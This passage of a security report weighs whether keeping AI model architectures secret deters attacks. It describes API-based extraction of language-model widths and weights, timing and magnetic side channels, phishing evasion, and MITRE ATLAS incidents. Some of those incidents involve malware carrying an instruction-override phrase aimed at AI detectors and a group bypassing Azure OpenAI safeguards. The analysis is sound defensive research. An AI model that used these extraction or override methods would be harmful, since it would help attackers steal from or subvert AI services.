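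Real models round their numbers, so no column is ever an exact mixture of others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore measured how much of the data lay along each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the method gave 757. The team traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

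### What the width cost in 2024

No commercial service that the team knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the score of any token, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word. An attacker could use this to push unlikely tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and then subtract the bias to find their original scores.

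With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
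| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The copied layer was nearly exact, apart from a mixing of its columns that cannot be determined from the scores alone. The team copied only that layer and saw no obvious way to reach the ones beneath it.

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had worked independently, using almost the same method, and spent less than $1,000. In nearly 6,000 outputs, they found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo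 probably used about that many for each token. It could have many more in total if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini's team wrote that they had first discovered the method in 2020. Two groups found the same attack separately, which suggests that keeping it secret would not have protected the models for long.

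Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving the leak unfixed, because customers can use it too. The set of scores that a model can produce works as a signature that changes when the provider retrains the last layer. A customer who records this signature can detect an unannounced update, or catch a company selling someone else's open model under its own name. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only other parts of the model.

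### How providers restricted their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI separated two features that were dangerous together, logit bias and log probabilities. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that since 3 March the bias had still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned. The user had relied on the old behaviour to see the probabilities of particular tokens and asked for a way round the change. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user pointed out that the interface now returned the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top five.

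Carlini and colleagues had suggested this kind of separation because their attack was ten times cheaper with both features than with one. They also considered adding noise to the scores, limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt, and disguising the width. A provider can disguise the width by adding extra columns to the last layer and feeding them small random numbers. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768 this way, with little effect on its predictions.

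Hiding the log probabilities while keeping the bias would not have stopped the attack. An attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score relative to the others. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing one full set of scores this way would take 800,000 queries for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with 20,000 using log probabilities. They knew of no way to recover full scores from an interface without the bias.

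*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 log probabilities from a single query can reveal how precisely a model stores its scores. The researchers search for a constant that, when added to all 20 values, turns them into numbers that a particular format can represent. They found that the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

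### NightVision

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the restrictions had worked. Their attack, NightVision, has no access to logit bias and uses only the log probability of the token the model chose and the time the reply took.

The rank argument requires scores for the same tokens under many prompts, and without a bias the attacker has to wait for those tokens to come up by chance. NightVision therefore uses 20,000 short nonsense prompts, chosen so that the model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens, and sends each prompt up to a million times. It then discards prompts and tokens with missing scores until the table is complete. Because this table is noisier than the 2024 tables, the sharp drop becomes a gentle bend, and the width is harder to determine.

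Timing supplies the depth. The time a language model needs to read a long prompt is approximately

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, and d the width. The attacker finds α and β by timing open models, measures T for the target, and solves for L. The total number of weights then follows from the usual proportions of a language model. With those of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, it is about

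P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers give 8.0 billion weights.

An error in the width carries over into the other estimates. Timing determines only the product of the depth L and the width d, so if the estimated width is a quarter too high, the estimated depth is a fifth too low. The estimated number of weights in the layers, which depends on Ld², is then a quarter too high.

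Ellis and colleagues ran the attack on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights. On average, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10 per cent for 12, but the hardest cases were off by 49 to 64 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models were easier, with an average error of 9 per cent. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent on average, even when the team supplied an accurate width.

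An average error of 23 per cent is often too large to tell neighbouring designs apart. The first Llama models came in widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, each 23 to 30 per cent larger than the one before. To estimate size, the team also used a model's internal proportions where it had them on record, which an attacker facing an unknown model could not do.

The attack is also expensive. The median model required about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens and $2 million at $5. At roughly 40 tokens per query, that is ten billion queries, which would take almost four months at a thousand per second and give the provider plenty of time to notice.

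Ellis and colleagues estimated that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack. The comparison favours NightVision, because they counted it as successful once its estimate was within 30 per cent, while the earlier attack usually gave the width almost exactly. They acknowledged that a more efficient method may exist. Still, the restrictions raised the cost from a few hundred dollars for a nearly exact answer to hundreds of thousands for a rough one.

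The team ran NightVision on models they hosted themselves. On a commercial service, other customers' requests and unfamiliar hardware would disturb the timing. The Qwen 3.5 models they tested needed a different value of β from the rest, so an attacker would do better to identify the model family first.

Some newer services may not return even one log probability. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting log probabilities from both of those OpenAI models with reasoning turned off. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. OpenAI notes in its developer documentation that the available options differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Without log probabilities, NightVision cannot estimate the width, and its timing measurements give only the product of width and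 depth.

### Size and identity from ordinary replies

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the size of models using only the text of their replies, which a provider cannot withhold. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some asked for the founding years of minor institutions, and others for the field and one piece of work of a little-known computer scientist. A model cannot deduce such facts, so it must store them in its weights. Earlier research suggests that each weight can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge.

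Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and then calibrated the test on 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 15.9 percentage points. To check the method, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 per cent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 per cent.

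For closed models, Li gave ranges that extend a factor of about 3.2 above and below each estimate. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The real uncertainty is larger above about one trillion weights, where the calibration uses only two open models. The test requires far fewer resources than NightVision, but it does not show the number or width of a model's layers.

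A model that refuses to answer questions looks smaller than it is. Since 15.9 points correspond to a factor of ten in size, a model that loses 10 points by refusing questions will appear less than a quarter of its true size. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributed the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model, and treated such figures as lower limits. A provider could presumably lower the estimate deliberately by training its model to say "I don't know" more often.

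Other researchers try to identify the model instead of measuring it. Pasquini and colleagues presented LLMmap in 2025. According to Li, it identifies with more than 95 per cent accuracy which of 42 model versions is behind an interface. It compares the model's replies with those of known models, so it cannot describe a model that is not among them.

Li also proposed a test for common ancestry. If two models often give the same wrong answers to obscure questions, such as the year a small museum opened, they probably share weights or one derives from the other, because such errors rarely match by chance. Li used this test to distinguish models that share weights, models that developers had trained further, and models retrained from scratch.

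Learning a model's name can help an attacker far more than learning its width. Suppose Pellworth also runs a help-desk chatbot on an open language model and doesn't say which one. A seller who identifies the model can download its weights and prepare attacks on an exact or nearly exact copy. If the model were a closed one, such as GPT-5.5, identifying it would not give the seller a copy to work with.

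The same tests are useful to customers. Li cites Gao and colleagues, who checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights.

### Side channels

Someone who can get close to the hardware can investigate a model's architecture without relying on the model's answers. The current a graphics card draws varies with the calculation it is doing, and this current creates a magnetic field around the card's power cable. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded this field with a $3 sensor placed within a few millimetres of the cable.

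The card runs a network one step at a time and pauses briefly between steps, so the signal drops sharply at each boundary. Maia and colleagues recorded 500 networks of known design and trained a recurrent neural network to label each moment of the signal with the type of step that produced it. They used other networks to estimate the details of each layer, such as its size. These estimates weren't always consistent with each other, so they then searched for the closest set in which every layer's output matched the next layer's input.

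The team recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Across all 64, correcting the recovered sequence took an average of about 12 changes per 100 steps. The recording needed only one query, and neither the content of the pictures nor the model's answers mattered.

Maia and colleagues then tested whether the recovered designs were good enough for a transfer attack. They trained a new network with each design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used it to create adversarial examples. For comparison, they did the same with networks built to the target's known design. None of these surrogates had the target's weights. The table gives success rates for designs recovered from one type of graphics card. The last column shows the success rate an attacker would have achieved by always using a ResNet-18, whatever the target's design.

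| Target | Recovered design (%) | Known design (%) | Always ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 80.3 |
| VGG-11 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| VGG-16 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 86.6 |
| AlexNet | 60.2 | 62.7 | 30.6 |

The recovered designs worked about as well as the known ones. The method's training set included versions of ResNet and VGG, which probably made those designs easier to recognise. But the team got similar results on four uncommon digit classifiers that were not in the training set.

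Knowing the design helped a lot against AlexNet but not against VGG-16, where the mismatched ResNet-18 did 12 points better. Across the five targets other than ResNet-18, knowing the design added about 9 points on average. This is a little more than the 6 or so points that Miller and Vosoughi's experiments suggest, and much less than the difference Alecci and colleagues found.

For the magnetic attack to work, the attacker must feed the network a large batch of pictures at once, often 64 or more, and should own the same type of card as the target to train the method. When Maia and colleagues left the target's type of card out of the training data, the accuracy of the labels ranged from 61 to 94 per cent, depending on how similar the other cards were. A few simple measures defeat the attack, including processing one picture at a time and running another heavy program on the same card. Adding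 useless steps to the network also disrupts the attack, but it slows the network's replies.

A seller could hardly get a sensor into Pellworth's data centre. The attack is a greater danger to a company that installs its model on a customer's premises or sells it inside a machine. Software can sometimes replace physical access. Carlini and colleagues mention that Wei and colleagues had earlier shown that an attacker running a program on the same server as a model can recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

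### Models inside phones

An app that runs a model on the phone has to include the model, so its user has both the architecture and the weights. Apple's NeuralHash is a well-known case. In August 2021, Apple announced a system to check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse as iPhones uploaded them to iCloud. NeuralHash, a neural network on the phone, would turn each photograph into a short code. It was designed to give slightly different copies of the same picture the same code.

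Apple had already included a version of the network in its operating system. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had found the files and published a way to convert them into a standard format. Others soon used the converted network to produce pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It kept the details of that check secret, so attackers could study only one of the two networks the design depended on. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

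Ordinary apps are exposed in the same way. In *Robustness of On-Device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) examined models from hundreds of Android apps and found that many were very similar, because developers had fine-tuned the same public models. Phones usually store a network in a format designed for running it, which makes calculating gradients inconvenient. The team therefore looked for the most similar model in a public collection, used it to create adversarial examples, and tried those on the app. The attack worked on all ten apps they tested.

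If Pellworth moved its classifier into its phone app to save on server costs, deleting the blog post would achieve little. The seller could extract the file, recognise the ResNet-50 and test pictures on the actual model without uploading anything. Encrypting the file would slow the seller down, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it.

### Which recovered details are useful

Oh and colleagues and Maia and colleagues both used the recovered design of an image classifier in an attack. The studies of language models did not take this step. Carlini and colleagues wrote that there appeared to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the last layer, and left its use in other attacks to future research. Ellis and colleagues measured the accuracy and cost of their estimates, and Li measured size. None of them tested whether knowing a language model's width or depth helps an attacker,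 and no published experiment appears to have shown that it does.

Finlayson and colleagues came closest, finding that an attacker who knows a model's output space (all the sets of scores it can produce) can reconstruct each new set with about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more. This would reduce the queries needed to copy a model's behaviour or reconstruct a hidden prompt from its outputs, but they carried out neither attack. The saving comes from knowing the output space, not just the model's width, 4,096, and it depended on the bias feature that providers have since restricted. The researchers thought that the width alone would not help a competitor improve its own model.

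Width and depth probably matter little. None of the 30 jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues reproduced required either number. A gradient-based attack needs actual weights, and a surrogate with the same width but unrelated weights may be no better than any other. Even for image classifiers, the depth of a ResNet surrogate made almost no difference in Mao and colleagues' tests.

An attacker would find it more useful to know whether a service caps the number of tokens each expert processes, because Hayes and colleagues' attack on mixture-of-experts models depends on such a cap. No study has shown that the rank of the scores, the timing of replies or a test of obscure facts can reveal whether a service has one.

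## Recorded attacks and surveys of practitioners

Researchers attack models to show that an attack is possible, while criminals want money or access and usually take the easiest way to get it. The case for keeping architectures secret is stronger if criminals also work from attack papers, so it matters whether anyone has caught them doing it.

### Phishing pages in a review queue

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords and other data.

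In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. Two researchers examined 100 phishing pages and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the name or logo, stretched the logo, or had a pattern in the background. A phisher can do all of this with an ordinary image editor. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had computed a gradient, and noted that the tricks had been familiar for decades. Email spammers had long done something similar by misspelling words that filters associate with spam. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives this as an example of a real attack on a learned system.

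A sample of 100 pages cannot rule out a small number of more sophisticated attackers. Even if the pages were a random sample, finding no gradient-based attacks among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3 per cent, because at that share a sample of 100 would contain none roughly 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also acknowledged that they could not verify the strategies they had inferred, which would have required asking the phishers.

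A review queue also leaves out the most successful attacks. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a commercial detector of this kind that compares each page with the websites of known brands and calculates its confidence that the page is imitating one of them. It treats high-confidence pages as phishing and low-confidence pages as harmless, and sends only the pages in between to a security expert. An adversarial example that worked perfectly would get a low confidence score and never reach the expert.

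In *ATLAS*, MITRE lists the altered logos as an incident and adds that they evaded only the model that compares a page's appearance with that of known brands. Other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues also studied, has four layers. The early layers block bulk attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers get no immediate response and may not know that a model has assessed them. Knowing the architecture of the last layer's network would help only a spammer who had already got past the earlier layers.

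The attacker's time matters too. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Attack papers usually count queries but not hours of work, so they can understate the effort an attack takes.

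Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that defences which work only against poorly informed attackers still have value, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues set a stricter standard, judging defences by how well they withstand an attacker with full knowledge. A secret architecture is at best a defence against poorly informed attackers, and it would not have stopped anyone from blurring a logo.

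### Later studies of evasive pages

Later research on phishing has mostly found the same kinds of tricks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and ran them through detectors from the research literature. They examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages exploited a step in the detection process, for instance by removing the login form. Others imitated harmless logos, deleted the logo or changed its colour. One page displayed "facebook" in capitals and a different font.

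These failures are weaker evidence about attackers' intentions than the pages from the company's queue, because the phishers may never have heard of the research detectors and some pages may have evaded detection by accident. When Ji and colleagues made their own adversarial logos, the attacks transferred from one detector to another, so more advanced methods would probably work, but phishers seem to have had little need for them.

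*Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) examined 13,000 phishing pages and found five reasons why they escaped detection. Phishers used trusted web services to disguise their addresses, and wrote pages with code similar to that of legitimate pages. They hid content in scripts that run only in the visitor's browser, or showed it only after a person had interacted with the page. Some asked for unusual information, such as identity documents, instead of passwords. To hide content from the model altogether, a phisher needs to know how detectors collect pages, but not what kind of network examines them.

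Crude tricks can also make a phishing page easier for people to recognise. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 people, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half altered ones. The altered pages included some of the 100 from the company's detector. People recognised these real evasive pages as phishing more often than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers had told participants to look for phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. Draganovic and colleagues gave their 126 participants no such warning, and some evasive pages fooled nearly all of them.

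Phishers could avoid this drawback by making changes too small to see, so they have a reason to adopt research methods if these become cheap enough. According to one comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the main expense is "the engineering part of building a tool" that can produce varied attacks. AI agents that write working attacks from papers reduce that expense, so phishers may now do more than the evidence from 2022 shows.

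Newer papers add little evidence on this point. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, also reports no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this. It adds that outsiders cannot normally query such systems, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one, instead of computing gradients.

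### The ID.me fraud

One man defeated a face-recognition identity check without knowing anything about the model behind it. Between October 2020 and December 2021, he filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California. The state relied on ID.me, a company that checks applicants' identities by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document.

According to MITRE, the man collected other people's names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. He used them to obtain forged driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. For each application he uploaded the licence, put on the same wig and took a selfie. ID.me accepted the forged licences, and the state approved dozens of the claims. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022) reported the prosecutors' early estimate of $900,000 in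 losses, but the total turned out to be at least $3.4 million. In May 2023, a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

The face recognition correctly matched the two pictures, since both showed the same man. The check failed because it accepted the forged licence. Neither a more robust network nor a secret architecture would have prevented the fraud. The man needed to know the steps of the check, but ID.me's website explained them, as it had to for genuine applicants.

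### Attacks on models and on the software around them

MITRE classifies 18 of the first 61 case studies in *ATLAS* as incidents and the rest as exercises, in which researchers or testers demonstrated an attack. Many of the incidents have little to do with how a model works.

Seven of the 18 incidents concern the software, files or accounts around a model. Intruders took over unprotected servers running Ray, a program for managing AI workloads, and some used them to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals used stolen passwords and keys to run language models at other people's expense. Someone added an instruction to delete users' files to Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error kept it from running. In two more incidents, attackers used an AI service as a tool, including one in which malware from the Russian state-backed group APT28 used a language model to write its commands. None of these attackers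 needed to know a model's architecture.

Another seven incidents involve attempts to fool or corrupt a model through its inputs or training data.

| Target | What the attackers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Sent it abusive messages, which influenced what it wrote | Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours |
| Face recognition at a Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Hijacked the camera input | Two people collected $77 million |
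| VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, 2020 | Uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program | The copies kept their ransomware label, though some would not run |
| ID.me, 2020–21 | Used forged licences and matching wigs | At least $3.4 million in false claims |
| Commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Altered brand logos | Fooled one model but not the whole system |
| Identity checks at financial services, 2024 | Sold a tool for making fake documents and selfie videos | Criminals could use it to open fraudulent accounts |
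| AI malware detectors, 2025 | Hid instructions to the AI inside malware | Failed on the models that researchers tested |

The other two incidents concern language models. Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-2139 had gathered exposed customer credentials and built tools to bypass the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had sent about 16 million queries to its model Claude through about 24,000 accounts and used the answers to train their own models.

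None of MITRE's summaries of the 18 incidents mentions an attacker who identified the target's architecture, prepared an input on a surrogate model, worked from a research paper or used AI to turn a paper into an attack. MITRE rates searching for published attacks as only "demonstrated", meaning it has seen the technique in exercises but not in an incident. The summaries therefore describe no case like that of the seller who reads Pellworth's blog post and looks up attacks on ResNet-50.

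However, attackers also borrow public ideas. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a standard research method. The instruction hidden in the malware opened with a well-known phrase that tells a language model to ignore its earlier instructions. Both methods need only a way to send text to a model, so hiding the architecture would not have prevented either.

### What practitioners report

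In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that some had experienced evasion or poisoning attacks. They concluded that such incidents are less common than ordinary security incidents. Their estimate was the first to include real incidents that the media had not reported, so public records such as *ATLAS* must be missing some cases. They also cite 15 earlier interviews with practitioners that found evidence of rudimentary attacks.

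Many companies may not be able to recognise an attack on a model. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. Another survey, which Grosse and colleagues cite, found low security awareness among its 83 participants. Companies may have improved since, but a low number of reported attacks from that period is weak evidence that few took place.

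Practitioners have said less about what they think attackers know. At a research seminar in July 2022, Grosse presented results from a survey of practitioners, and some attendees from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues began their study soon afterwards, and the phishing pages they later examined are consistent with this opinion.

A survey's wording also affects what its answers can show. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asks whether respondents have encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project, and how severe it was. Someone could answer yes because of a stolen password or an adversarial example. Yuan and colleagues make the broader criticism that interview studies depend on how well participants understand attacks on models. Even a well-informed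 engineer cannot report an attack that nobody noticed, and will rarely know what the attacker had read.

### Rare or unnoticed

Attackers may seldom prepare from research papers because easier methods work. Phishers confused a commercial detector by editing logos, a man in a wig obtained millions of dollars, and criminals used stolen credentials to run language models for free. Attackers who can succeed with such methods have little reason to build a surrogate model.

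This explanation is less convincing where crude changes defeat the attacker's purpose. A seller on Pellworth's marketplace could get a photograph of a weapon past the classifier by blurring it heavily, but buyers need to see what they are buying. The seller would therefore gain more from a subtle change than would a phisher who can leave out a logo.

Alternatively, such attacks may happen but go unnoticed or unreported. A transfer attack leaves few traces, because the attacker may need only one upload. If it works, the company's records show an approved picture, much like any other classifier mistake. Companies that discover an attack may also prefer not to publicise it.

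Finding no recorded attacks is weak evidence of how many took place if few attacks come to light. If attackers carried out 1,000 transfer attacks, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of someone recognising and publishing it, there would be about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none appeared in the public record.

Both explanations can be true, perhaps for different kinds of attacker. For phishing and identity fraud, the evidence favours the view that attackers use easier methods. For uses of AI where nobody has examined the failures, the lack of recorded cases doesn't show which explanation is right.

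Better evidence would come from checking what models let through, as well as the cases where they are uncertain. Pellworth's staff could inspect a random sample of approved listings, keep every prohibited item they find, and run those pictures through popular public networks. A picture prepared using one of these networks should fool that network too, while an ordinary photograph that happened to confuse Pellworth's classifier would be less likely to. If several companies did this and found almost no prepared pictures, that would be good evidence that such attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues called for research on this kind of forensics, and acknowledged that real attackers might be computing gradients even though no one can prove it yet.

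User reports can also reveal attacks that automatic systems miss. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied messages that recipients at five companies had reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security layer. This method misses messages that also fooled the recipient. Criminal investigations could fill part of that gap, because a seized computer may contain attack code, a surrogate model or the papers its owner had read.

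A company would need to compare attacks before and after disclosing an architecture to find out whether the disclosure affected them. If Pellworth kept samples from before its engineer's blog post, it could check whether pictures that also fool the public ResNet-50 became more common afterwards.

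## Guidance, laws and companies' decisions on disclosure

Nobody has recorded an attacker using a blog post like Pellworth's, but security organisations still advise companies to be careful about writing one. Companies weigh that advice, and their own wish to keep information from competitors, against the interests of customers, regulators and researchers who want to know more about the models.

### What security guidance recommends

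In MITRE's *ATLAS*, the measure Limit Public Release of Information (AML.M0000) advises organisations to limit what they publish about the AI in their products, because attackers can use such details to choose targets and tailor attacks. The measure also covers researchers' names, department structures and physical locations, because outsiders might infer techniques, architectures or datasets from them. A seller who knew who had built Pellworth's classifier could read those engineers' papers and watch their conference talks. A job advertisement asking for experience with residual networks would be nearly as useful to the seller.

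A companion measure, Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001), covers the data, algorithms, architectures and saved models that an organisation uses in production, and any that closely resemble them.

MITRE's notes describe the first measure more narrowly than its name suggests. They advise organisations to limit the connection between the methods they publish and the models they run, to hinder people who search technical papers. They also advise withholding details that link research on known attacks to an organisation's own system, to hinder people who look for such attacks. Pellworth's engineer could have followed this advice and still published most of the post. An article comparing five image networks fine-tuned on second-hand listings would teach other engineers just as much without naming the one Pellworth had chosen.

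The measure now covers language models and agents. MITRE advises against publishing prompt templates, the sources a system retrieves documents from, the tools an agent can use, and the words or events that activate the agent. For Pellworth's help-desk chatbot, these details may be more sensitive than the number of layers in its model. None of the 30 jailbreaks in Fang and colleagues' collection required knowing the number of layers.

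OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free advice on software security. Its *General controls* includes a similar control, #DISCRETE, which is to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers select or tailor an attack. OWASP recommends treating these details as an asset, much like customer records, so that someone classifies them, staff learn to protect them and the company includes them in its risk analysis. It also recommends that companies consider the risk before publishing technical articles and keep technical details out of a model's output.

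OWASP also sees an advantage in choosing a type of model that attackers know less well. An unusual network trained from scratch would leave the seller without a matching public backbone, but few companies can afford to train one. If Pellworth downloads an unusual backbone instead, the seller can download it too. Researchers have also spent less time looking for faults in unfamiliar designs. For example, vision transformers seemed harder to fool than convolutional networks until two teams tried altering a single patch.

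The same OWASP guidance also suggests honeypots, which are fake systems set up to detect intruders. One of its examples is documentation that a company appears to have exposed by accident and that leads the reader to such a system. Pellworth could adapt the idea by naming the wrong network in a document that only a snooper would find. Pictures that an attacker prepared using that network should fool it, so Pellworth could run a copy of the network and treat any listing that fools it as suspicious. Putting the false name in a public blog post would be worse, because it would also mislead customers.

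OWASP says companies must weigh #DISCRETE against another of its controls, #AI TRANSPARENCY. Under that control, companies tell users roughly how a model works, how the developer trained it and on what kind of data, how accurate and robust they can expect it to be, and what security risks remain. OWASP advises companies to minimise the information that helps attackers while still being transparent. This works when the facts users need are different from the facts that help attackers. For example, without naming the network, Pellworth could tell customers that its classifier is a public image network fine-tuned on listings and that it misses a certain share of prohibited items. The approach works less well when a customer needs to know which network it is.

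### Which step each measure obstructs

MITRE links each measure to the techniques it should hinder. The table covers the measures most relevant to a transfer attack. The limits in the last column come from MITRE's notes and from the experiments on transfer and extraction.

| Measure | Steps it obstructs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Don't connect published work to production systems (AML.M0000) | Searching papers and blogs, finding relevant attacks, building a surrogate | An attacker can guess a popular design |
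| Withhold datasets, architectures and saved models (AML.M0001) | Collecting files, building a surrogate | Little use if the model started from a public release |
| Return less detailed answers (AML.M0002) | Identifying the model family, copying the model, checking that an attack works | A transfer attack may need only one answer |
| Limit queries (AML.M0004) | The same steps, and attacks by trial and error | No help against attacks prepared offline |
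| Run the model on the company's own servers (AML.M0017) | Extracting the model from a phone or other device | Attackers can still use surrogates |
| Train the model to resist adversarial examples (AML.M0003) | The attack itself, including transfer | Some attacks still succeed |

The two disclosure measures make it harder to build a good surrogate, but MITRE does not list either as protection against the transfer attack itself. Once the seller has a good surrogate, Pellworth has to rely on a more robust classifier or on screening the uploads.

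There is still a case for acting early. MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. In its entry on searching open technical databases, MITRE warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop such searches, because they take place outside the organisation's defences, and recommends reducing the amount and sensitivity of the data available to outsiders. Pellworth cannot see who reads its blog, so it can influence this step only when it decides whether to publish. That decision is also hard to reverse, because copies of a deleted post can survive in web archives.

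### How independent the guides are

Other official guidance mostly agrees. In *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, listed reducing the available information about a model as one of its controls. It also recommended using models that adversarial examples transfer to less easily, which would help even if the attacker knew the design.

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on three defences against adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification (proving that no small change to an input can alter the answer). None of these depends on hiding the architecture. This emphasis differs from MITRE's, but the two are compatible, since a company can train a robust model and also say little about it.

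On 14 October, ISO/IEC (2026) published the newest standard, ISO/IEC 27090, which offers guidance on security threats to AI systems but imposes no requirements. ISO's summary, reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, covers what organisations need to protect, "from training data to AI models", and names data poisoning and model theft as threats, but doesn't mention withholding an architecture. OWASP reports that it contributed a substantial part of the standard's content, so the standard is unlikely to contradict #DISCRETE.

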